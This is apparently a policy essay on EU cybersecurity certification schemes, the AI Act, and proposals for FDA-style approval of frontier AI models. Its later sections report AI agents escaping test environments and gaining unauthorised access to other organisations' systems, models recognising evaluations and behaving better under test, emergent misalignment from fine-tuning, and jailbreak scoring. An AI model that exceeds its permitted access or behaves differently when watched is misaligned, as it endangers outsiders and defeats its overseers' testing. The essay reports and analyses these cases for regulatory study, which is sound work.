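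A maker that assesses its own product at the basic level issues an *EU statement of conformity* and takes legal responsibility for it. Above that level, an outside body must certify the product. A national accreditation body checks the competence of certification bodies and accredits them for up to five years at a time. At the high level, the national authority can issue the certificate itself, approve each certificate before a certification body issues it, or delegate the task to a certification body.

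The national authorities also enforce the rules. They can audit certifiers and certificate holders, enter their premises and impose penalties. Since an authority may both issue certificates and supervise their holders, the law requires it to keep the two activities strictly separate.

Every member state must recognise a certificate issued in any other, so a careless certifier in one country affects buyers in all of them. EASA avoids this problem by certifying aircraft designs itself. The Cybersecurity Act relies on peer review instead. At least every five years, the Commission and the authorities of two or more other countries examine how each national authority works.

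### What EUCC tests

EUCC, the first scheme, covers many kinds of hardware and software products. It uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation that 17 member states already used, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* created the scheme, which has applied since 27 February 2025. EUCC offers only the substantial and high levels and doesn't allow self-assessment.

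An evaluation starts with the *security target*, a document that states the security requirements the product claims to meet. The applicant can write its own or follow a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as passports. The applicant gives the laboratory the evidence, including source code where necessary. The laboratory tests the security functions and looks for weaknesses. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue the certificate.

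The applicant has some control over what the laboratory tests. A router maker could have the router's encrypted management connection evaluated and leave out the rest of the software. The certificate or the accompanying report must make such limits clear. Since an amendment in December 2025, ENISA has had to publish the security target too.

The Common Criteria grade the search for weaknesses in a product from 1 to 5. The accompanying evaluation method gives each attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The product must withstand every attack that scores below a certain total.

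| Vulnerability level | EUCC assurance level | Attacks that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Substantial | Those scoring below 10 |
| 3 | High | Those scoring below 14 |
| 4 | High | Those scoring below 20 |
| 5 | High | Those scoring below 25 |

Suppose the easiest successful attack on a firewall takes an expert (6 points) about six weeks (7 points) and brief access to the device (1 point), with public documents and ordinary equipment (0 points each). The total is 14, so the firewall can reach level 3, which counts as high. If the expert needed only three weeks (4 points), the total would be 11, and the firewall could get no more than a substantial certificate. (Smart cards and some other devices have their own versions of this scoring.)

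"High" therefore covers a wide range of products, from this firewall to a chip that withstands months of attacks by a team with specialised equipment. The official label shows both the assurance level and the vulnerability level, and buyers should look at both.

Levels 4 and 5 are normally available only for smart cards and similar devices, hardware with protective casings, and a few other products with a listed protection profile. The EU has agreed detailed evaluation methods only for these products. For any other product, a national authority has to approve a method case by case, and can do so only in exceptional circumstances.

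### Patches and expiry

A certificate applies to one exact version of a product. The holder must make sure that what it sells under the certificate is "strictly identical" to what the laboratory evaluated. If the holder changes the product and wants to keep the certificate, it must send the certification body an analysis of the change's effects. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, while a major one needs a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results.

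The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance the certificate provides, and gives the removal of an exploitable vulnerability as an example. A company that repairs a serious flaw may therefore have to pay for another evaluation, which gives it a reason not to repair it. However, the company must report any vulnerability that may affect the certificate, and the certification body can suspend the certificate until the company repairs the flaw.

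EUCC also has a faster route for companies whose update process was part of the original evaluation. Such a company can apply a patch and, within five working days, take one of these steps:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated part, the company reports it, and the certificate stays as it is.
- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the company sends it to the laboratory for review.
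- If it repairs a confirmed critical vulnerability, the company sends it for re-evaluation but may release it to customers at the same time.

The last rule is the most useful because it puts customers' safety ahead of the certificate's accuracy. It does not allow the same shortcut for a major change that repairs a less serious flaw.

A certificate lasts up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. An unchanged product can become less secure in that time as attackers improve. The holder can ask for a re-assessment against current attacks. If the product fails, the certification body must withdraw the certificate but may issue a new one with a different scope.

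### Who gets certified

France's cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates six weeks after the scheme began to apply. One was for a Thales smart card for tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. By October 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, the official register, listed 112 certificates. Of the first 50 entries, 12 are for electronic travel documents such as passports, and most of the rest are for other smart cards, chips and the software on them. The register also includes network equipment, gateways for smart electricity meters and a program for deleting files.

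For a scheme open to almost any digital product, 112 is a small number. The kinds of product certified suggest that few companies think a certificate is worth the cost unless a law or large customer requires one. EU rules require certain protection profiles for tachographs and for devices that create legally binding electronic signatures, and governments want proof that passport chips are secure.

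More laws may soon require cybersecurity certificates. The Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, sets security requirements for most digital products and lets the Commission make certificates compulsory for some critical ones. The Cybersecurity Act also requires the Commission to assess regularly whether any certification scheme should become mandatory. The first assessment was due by the end of 2023, a month before the first scheme was adopted.

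Private companies can also issue certificates. Applus+ Laboratories (2026) issued its first on 30 June, at the substantial level, for Wi-Fi equipment made by the Chinese company H3C. Applus+ was both the testing laboratory and the certification body. The certification body's review of the laboratory's work is supposed to be a second check, but it is probably less independent when both teams work for the same company.

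The register also includes products from Chinese manufacturers other than H3C, such as Hikvision cameras and ZTE network equipment. In 2023 the Commission said that ZTE posed a materially higher risk than other suppliers of 5G networks, largely because of the Chinese state's possible influence. ZTE's certificate can still be valid, because EUCC tests a product's technology and doesn't consider which government might put pressure on its maker. Some governments wanted the scheme for cloud services to take that pressure into account.

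### The cloud scheme

The Commission asked ENISA for a cloud certification scheme, known as EUCS, in late 2019. ENISA published a first draft about a year later. The dispute that followed was mainly about American law, which lets US authorities order American companies to hand over data under their control, even if it is stored in Europe.

France wanted the highest level of the scheme to guarantee immunity from foreign laws of this kind. Under drafts from 2022 and 2023, providers at that level would have had to have their headquarters in the EU and store and process data there. This would have shut out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have most of the European cloud market. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected. A March 2024 draft dropped the sovereignty requirements, and a group of European companies including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom protested.

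The Commission has adopted neither version. ENISA's Malatras (2025) still described EUCS as "close to delivery". In January 2026, the Commission wrote in a Q&A that work on it was "expected to resume". The Commission now wants to deal with sovereignty in two laws, a new Cybersecurity Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, and leave the technical requirements to EUCS.

This division makes sense. Data that a foreign court can obtain is not fully confidential, so France had a reasonable point about security. But whether European governments should trust American companies is a question of foreign and trade policy, which Parliament and the Council have the authority to settle and ENISA's working group did not.

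### The Cybersecurity Act 2 proposal

The Commission proposed the new Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) describes the implementation of the certification framework as "stalled" and notes that the first scheme came nearly five years after the original Act. It attributes the delay to debates about data sovereignty, technical difficulties and problems turning drafts into legal acts. Staffing may also have contributed, since the European Commission's *evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026) found that the agency struggled to fill specialised posts.

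The proposal would change certification in three main ways. ENISA would normally have one year to draft a scheme after the Commission requests it. Organisations such as hospitals and power companies could certify their *cyber posture*, meaning how well they protect their own systems. A certificate could also create a presumption that its holder complies with other EU laws, such as the NIS2 Directive on the cybersecurity of critical sectors.

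ENISA would also maintain the schemes and charge fees for supporting that work. According to *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the agency's budget would average €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% more than in 2025.

The one-year target would not have prevented the worst delays so far, because most of the delay came after ENISA had produced a draft, when the Commission and the governments had to agree on the result. ENISA finished its draft of EUCC in 2021, but the scheme became law only in 2024. The first cloud draft took about a year, but six years after the request there is still no cloud scheme.

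Proof of legal compliance may matter more, because it would give companies a reason to want a certificate. The Commission considered making certification of cyber posture compulsory for essential organisations but decided to keep it voluntary. Parliament and the Council must now negotiate the proposal (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*). In September 2026, a Commission policy page still described it as a proposal.

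In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main European association, supports voluntary schemes that count as evidence of compliance but objects to other parts of the plan. It wants new schemes only where mature international standards leave a clear gap, and it fears that ENISA will write technical specifications that compete with those standards. It also wants to replace the existing stakeholder advisory group, which it calls "misused".

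DIGITALEUROPE's other main concern is the proposal's supply-chain section, which would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and restrict their equipment in critical networks. The Commission estimates that removing this equipment could cost mobile operators between €3.4 billion and €4.3 billion a year over five years. DIGITALEUROPE wants clear criteria and consultation with affected companies before any designation.

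This is also likely to be the most sensitive part for governments. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and formally naming a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern has diplomatic and commercial consequences. Governments couldn't agree on American cloud providers, and they may find it no easier to agree on Chinese suppliers.

### Certificates under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be secure against cyberattack. This includes attacks specific to AI, such as *data poisoning*, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the system learns to make certain mistakes. Under Article 42, a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet these requirements, but only as far as the certificate or statement covers them. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act creates a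 similar presumption.

That limit leaves Article 42 with little practical effect for now. A program that ranks job applicants might run on a server with a certified security chip, but the chip's certificate is no evidence that the training data are sound. Malatras lists five schemes that the Commission has requested, none of them specifically for AI: EUCC and those for cloud services, 5G, digital identity wallets and managed security services. In a 2023 report on standards, ENISA found that general information security standards could reduce many of the risks to AI systems if there was guidance on applying them to AI.

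Article 42 also doesn't help the provider of a frontier model as such, because Article 15 applies only to high-risk *systems*. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its infrastructure, but a cybersecurity certificate creates no presumption that the provider has done so.

### ENISA's part in the July 2026 action plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives ENISA two new tasks related to frontier models, both due by the end of 2026, but neither involves approving or certifying a model.

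The first is to help the Commission write guidance on access. Some AI companies offer their strongest models for cybersecurity only to selected organisations, and European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure often don't know how the companies choose. The guidance will suggest criteria for who should get access and under what security conditions. It will also include plans in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access. It won't impose new obligations on providers.

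ENISA's second task is to develop a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. An electricity company, for example, could test whether a model finds and repairs flaws in a simulated power grid, without putting the real one at risk. Participants will arrange their own access to the models, use their own tools and pay their own costs. The plan proposes that ENISA control admission to the platform and compile the results.

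This platform is separate from the EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027, which will assess systemic risks and how well providers reduce them. That capacity must cover cybersecurity and should also improve understanding of risks in areas such as biotechnology. It will give providers a European option for outside evaluation, support the AI Office and give early warning of new risks. The action plan states that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, so a good result will help a provider show compliance but won't be a certificate. Because most leading outside evaluators are based outside the EU, the Commission will also propose criteria that evaluators should meet under the Code of Practice.

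The Commission says the two kinds of testing are separate because they need different skills and resources. That is true for most risks. ENISA has no particular expertise in biology, for example. But the work will overlap for cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in a simulated power grid for the grid's operator could probably find them for an attacker, so the evaluators of systemic risk should see ENISA's results.

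### Are secure models safe models?

A security evaluation treats the product as a possible target and tests whether an outsider could steal its data, change it or make it stop working. Dangerous capabilities pose a different risk, which is that someone uses the model to cause harm, and that person may be a paying customer with authorised access. For example, a chatbot could protect its users' data perfectly and still explain to one of them how to make a nerve agent.

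Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Act lists ten objectives for certification schemes on products, services and processes, such as protecting data, limiting access, keeping records and removing known vulnerabilities. None covers harm that a legitimate user could do to other people with a product that works as intended. Article 46 limits such schemes to protecting data and the functions or services that products offer. A scheme that tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons would therefore need a new legal basis, not just a request to ENISA.

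Certifying a model's behaviour would be difficult even with that legal basis. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators can compare a product with its design documents and source code, which explain what each part is supposed to do. A frontier model has code for training and running it, but its behaviour depends mostly on weights that nobody can read in this way. Evaluators would have to rely much more on samples of its behaviour, and they have no agreed methods like those for smart cards.

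A security certificate would be more useful as evidence that a provider can protect its model's weights from theft. It could cover the provider's cyber posture, or it could be a high-level cloud certificate for its data centre. It would need to address employees as well as outside hackers, because someone with authorised access could copy the weights.

Certification could also cover the closed environments in which companies test AI agents. One objective in Article 51 is that "authorised persons, programs or machines" can reach only the data and functions they have rights to, and other objectives require records of what they accessed. An agent under test is such a program. A laboratory could check whether the environment keeps an agent off the internet, a precaution that matters more after OpenAI's incident of July 2026. The laboratory would not need to know why the agent might try to get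 out.

Safeguards against misuse are a harder case, because people do attack them. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. Suppose an expert needs a month to find one, using only public information, an ordinary account and a laptop. The attack scores 10 points on the Common Criteria scale, 6 for the expertise and 4 for the time. If no easier attack existed, the safeguards could pass at level 2 and count as substantial.

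That score would fall to 0 once the expert posted the prompt online, because anybody could then use it within a minute. Repeating an attack on a smart card usually still takes a card, equipment and some skill. A certificate valid for five years would therefore be poor evidence about a chatbot's safeguards, though the provider of a hosted model could block the published prompt the same day. The score also wouldn't indicate how much help the model gives once the safeguards fail, which evaluators have to measure with the safeguards switched off.

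## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for product approval

EU law lets an authority stop aircraft, medicines and the most dangerous chemicals before anyone sells or uses them. People who want the same for frontier models often call for an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. The FDA approves new drugs much as the EU does, except that the agency itself makes the final decision. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed such a regime to the US Congress in 2023. OpenAI also favoured licensing powerful models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Governments then lost interest until 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems.

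In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what makes product approval work for drugs and whether AI has the same features. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

### Required testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Both parts are necessary because a regulator without test data would have to guess which products to refuse, and companies would have little reason to look hard for problems if the regulator couldn't refuse their products.

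The veto also changes how companies behave long before the decision. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would otherwise collect, so the company runs more experiments, and these cost far more than the review. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the authority that will judge their next one. AI companies would have the same motive, since their newest models attract the most customers.

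AI regulation so far has mostly either required evaluations or let the government block a model, but not both. The AI Act makes providers evaluate the most capable models but doesn't let the Commission refuse a launch. In June 2026 the US government did the reverse when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. The government lifted the order on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

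| Regime | Must the company test first? | Can the authority stop the launch because of the results? |
|---|---|---|
| EU medicines law | Yes | Yes |
| REACH registration | Yes, depending on tonnage | No, only if the dossier is incomplete |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | No, it can only act afterwards |
| US order of June 2026 | No | It cut off access three days after the launch |

The American order shows that a government can act against a hosted model within days. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet before the launch and could not have known which result would lead to a ban.

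### What counts as the product

In drug regulation, the product is a molecule that is the same in every tablet, so doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model is harder to define as a product. Companies *fine-tune* models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, and connect them to software that lets them browse the web or run programs. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that a regulator could say when such changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

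Later evidence has strengthened this doubt. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Testing the original model would not have revealed this risk, and neither would a quick look at the training examples.

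Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule is clear, but it excludes nearly all fine-tuning. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning that model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold.

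Some researchers are trying to make models harder to alter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation, so the method is only a partial defence.

An authority could deal with much of this by approving a model together with its tools, safeguards and permitted changes, as EASA does with an aircraft design. The provider of a hosted model can comply with this approval because it controls the changes. Once a developer has published the weights, other people can modify the model too, so the approved version is only one of many.

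### Who the companies are

Every drug application has a *sponsor*, the company that submits the dossier and answers for it, even if someone else discovered the molecule. Regulators therefore always know whom to deal with, and sponsors have departments for dealing with regulators. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell suspected that approval works best in an industry with few companies, but they couldn't tell whether AI would end up with few companies.

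The top of the AI industry has few developers, which is the condition for product approval that AI meets best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, so a regulator could know every leading developer personally.

Thousands of companies build products on these models, and some make choices that affect safety, such as what an agent may do without asking. These companies often have less expertise than the model's developer and can't see how the model was trained. An approval system would have to specify which duties stay with the developer and which pass to the companies that deploy the model.

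### Tests that measure the risk

Carpenter and Ezell think that perhaps the most important obstacle to product approval for frontier AI is that its catastrophic risks are poorly understood compared with the risks of drugs. Toxicologists examining a new drug know that many drugs damage the liver, which blood tests detect the damage, and how often it leads to a transplant. With AI, some dangers have no known probability and others have not been identified yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

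Researchers have since run trials that look much more like medical trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with AI models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the whole sequence, so AI gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. However, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical single task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

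That range includes both a slight hindrance and a serious increase in danger. Because so few people succeeded, the researchers would have needed about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. Drug companies routinely run trials of that size. AI companies could afford to do the same, but the model being tested might no longer be the newest by the time the trial ended. Participants in this trial used models from the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in 2026.

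Unlike drugs, models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) presented models with a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

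Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 100 real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one in 1,000 tests. A run of 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of finding no misbehaviour, in which case the 3/*n* rule would put the rate below 0.3% when it is really 1%. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the error comes from the model behaving differently in tests than in use.

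It is also dangerous for a model to mistake reality for a test, because it may do things it would avoid if it knew that real people were affected. Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents, published in September 2026, found that its models, which had been told they were in a simulation, had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Some risks can still be measured well enough to support a decision. An authority can test whether a model finds serious software flaws or gives expert answers about virology, and a model that clearly can't do these things is unlikely to be hiding the ability. It is much harder to show that a capable model will never choose to do them, or that nobody will get past its safeguards. Today's tests are therefore better at identifying models that need strict control than at proving a capable model safe.

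### Seeing the tests and the training

Drug trials are hard to hide because companies register them, hospitals run them, and outside statisticians help design them. Even so, drug regulators don't see everything. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Regulators watch banks more closely, and American agencies employ over 60,000 people to examine financial institutions.

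AI laboratories test their models on their own computers, often without telling anyone. The 2026 incidents became public largely because the companies disclosed them, and the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An approval law could fix much of this by requiring laboratories to give inspectors access to their test records. The tests leave logs, and reading them is easier for an inspector than reconstructing a badly documented drug trial.

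Training is easier to notice than testing because it needs large data centres for weeks or months. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that companies that rent out computing power could report big training runs. This still works for the largest models, but more efficient training has made it less reliable. In January 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 chips in less than two months. That took around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the AI Act's threshold, so a regulator looking only for larger runs would have missed it.

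### Unapproved models

Carpenter and Ezell point out that doctors and insurers do much of the enforcement of drug approval rules. Someone who wants an unapproved cancer drug has trouble getting it, because doctors won't prescribe it and insurers won't pay for it. AI has no equivalent intermediaries, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a published model, even one from a developer in a country without approval rules.

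How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged about three months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. If the EU took 400 days to approve a model, its average for a medicine, people could download an equally capable open-weight model long before the decision.

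An approval law would still have considerable force, because the EU can ban cloud companies, app stores and large businesses from offering or using unapproved models, and most people use whatever comes with their phone or office software. It would be most effective against accidents and against harm from widely used products, and least effective against criminals and others willing to run a model themselves to misuse it.

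Foreign competition doesn't always lower standards. Europe once demanded less evidence for medicines than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that it moved towards the American standard. That took decades, however, and a drug approved elsewhere still had to be physically imported.

### Harm before sale

Approval at the point of sale assumes that a product does little harm before it is sold. The EU agencies' procedures mostly apply when a product is sold or used. The assumption is reasonable for a medicine that fails in development, because it stays on a shelf and nobody has much reason to steal it. But someone can steal an AI model during development, its developer can use it internally, and it can reach outside systems during a test, as happened in 2026.

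In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent left its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was making inquiries. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office's requests for information covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

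Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. That seems to describe a laboratory test exactly. There are three ways round it, of uneven quality:

- The exemption covers only activity *before* the model goes on the market. If a company was testing a model that it already sold, the exemption doesn't help. This is the Commission's best argument, but it depends on the date of each test.
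- Article 55 makes providers assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing a model. This duty would mean little if everything before launch were exempt. A court could reconcile the two by holding that a provider must account for risks from development once it sells the model.
- Testing in real-world conditions falls outside the exemption. But the Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape from a simulation hardly fits.

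If the company later sells the model, the Commission can at least ask what went wrong in testing. The gap is widest for a model that never goes on sale. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. A company can use such a model to write software or do research. A recital of the Act suggests that the rules don't apply if the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product is a borderline case.

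A strict approval requirement at the point of sale could make this worse. If approval took a year, a company would have good reason to use its best model in-house and sell a weaker one. The public would be safer from misuse by customers, but the risks of theft, accidents and loss of control would remain, and outsiders would know less about the strongest models than they do now. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups therefore asked the US Senate to require independent examination before both internal and external deployment.

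### How medicine controls its experiments

Medicines law also applies before a product is sold. Before a company gives an experimental drug to anyone in the EU, it needs permission under a separate law, Regulation 536/2014. The company applies through a single portal, but the member states where the trial will take place decide, not EMA. Their experts examine the science, and an ethics committee reviews the trial. The scientific assessment normally takes up to 45 days after the application is complete. During the trial, the company must report within seven days any unexpected reaction that causes or threatens death, and the authorities can stop the trial.

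The United States does this with less paperwork. A company files an *investigational new drug* application and may start trials after 30 days unless the FDA objects. In both places, regulators therefore decide at least twice on a drug, first on whether it can be tested in people and much later on whether it can be sold.

The rules for early trials became stricter after a disaster in London in March 2006. Doctors gave six healthy men a new antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. The dose was a small fraction of what monkeys had tolerated, but all six men became critically ill with organ failure. EMA's guidelines now advise waiting long enough to see how the first volunteer reacts before treating the next.

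An AI equivalent would require permission only for the most dangerous experiments. The laboratory would describe how it keeps the model off the internet, start with limited permissions and short runs, and extend them only after checking the records of earlier runs. The authority would have to give separate approval before employees could use the model in their daily work. The authority would need to act in days or weeks, since a laboratory may run thousands of tests on one model. It could approve a test environment once and let the laboratory use it repeatedly.

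The legal justification would have to differ from that of clinical trial law, which mainly protects the volunteers, because an escaped AI agent endangers outsiders unaware of the experiment. That is, if anything, a better reason for public control, but it also means that nobody in the trial will be the first to report a problem.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

The most detailed plan for approval is *Certified Safe* (2024), which copies the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a model above a large compute threshold. It would have to estimate how the model's abilities will develop and show that its security is adequate. During training, the regulator would write the requirements for deployment, and the developer would propose an experiment for each one. After the experiments, the regulator would issue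 a card that states how the developer may deploy the model and what it must monitor.

The best argument for the plan is that checkpoints would fit the way developers work, because there are few of the largest models and they already go through a standard sequence of planning, training, testing and release. The plan also covers theft and unauthorised internal use, which a check at sale would miss. But by the plan's own account, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee safety, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. The FAA built up its list over decades, largely from crash investigations.

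*Certified Safe* also relies on American aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. Aircraft certification was not at fault in the collision, but its failures contributed to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people outside the United States. The reliability of an approval depends on how well the product was examined, and the FAA had left much of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing's own staff.

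The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, makes a different case in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It values approval more as a way to produce information than as a barrier. Before the FDA could demand trials, even companies often didn't know whether their drugs worked. AI Now thinks a similar rule would force AI companies to find out what their products do and whether they bring the promised benefits. Experience with REACH weakens the sceptic's objection that registration could produce the same data without a veto, since many companies filed poor dossiers when they could sell their chemicals regardless.

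In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. It compares large AI models with the highest-risk medical devices and proposes approval at several stages, with the burden of proof on developers. The institute's later *New rules?* (2024) looks for lessons in the regulation of other high-technology sectors. Approval in stages is attractive because early stages can be cheap and quick, and only the riskiest models have to pass them all. Its weakness is again the tests, because a series of decisions based on the same unreliable evaluation isn't much safer than one.

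Critics worry most about delay. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs in the United States had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law made companies prove that their drugs worked. Regulators tend to be too cautious because people blame them for approving harmful drugs but hardly notice the patients who die waiting for good ones. A slow AI authority would cause similar harm if it held back a model that helps doctors find tumours or programmers repair hospital software.

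Defenders reply that the decline in new drugs began before 1962 and that many older drugs didn't work. Carpenter has also argued that approval can enlarge the market by making people more willing to use a product. Both replies have some force for medicine but are weaker for AI, because customers can judge its usefulness for themselves. The case for accepting delay in AI therefore has to rest on the danger to other people.

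The other main objection is that approval protects the companies that already have it. A large laboratory can employ a hundred people to write dossiers, but a university or start-up can't. This is already a complaint in the United States. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) complained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had seen it, while open-source developers had largely been left out.

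Critics fear that product approval would concentrate frontier AI in a few large companies. A high threshold for requiring approval partly addresses this concern, because a company that spends hundreds of millions on training can afford to prepare a dossier. Publishing the approval criteria would address more of it. But neither measure changes the fact that approval is easiest to run when a few large companies make all the products.

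Carpenter and Ezell take a position between the two camps. The FDA gained its power to refuse drugs gradually. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs already on sale. Drugs needed approval for safety from 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness from 1962. Lighter rules for AI could similarly teach regulators what to test before they receive the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this only works if society survives the disasters it learns from. Their gradual approach is sensible for ordinary harms, but for the few risks that could kill very large numbers of people, it would be better to give regulators the power to refuse approval early and have them use it sparingly while the tests improve.

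### Bills in the US Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals by early December 2026 that would let the government block a frontier model. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | Power over release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
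| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous one | Discussion draft, after an outline on 19 November |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal standards | Revised version of a bill from July |

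The MONITOR Act is the closest to medicines law, because a model would stay off the market until someone approved it. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, covering testing before internal deployment as well as before release, and would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other rules would take effect after 18 months, during which companies may replace their models more than once.

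The FRONTIER Act has changed since Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, as *Congress moves at tech pace* described. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, put the original threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's, with stricter duties for developers that spend more. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

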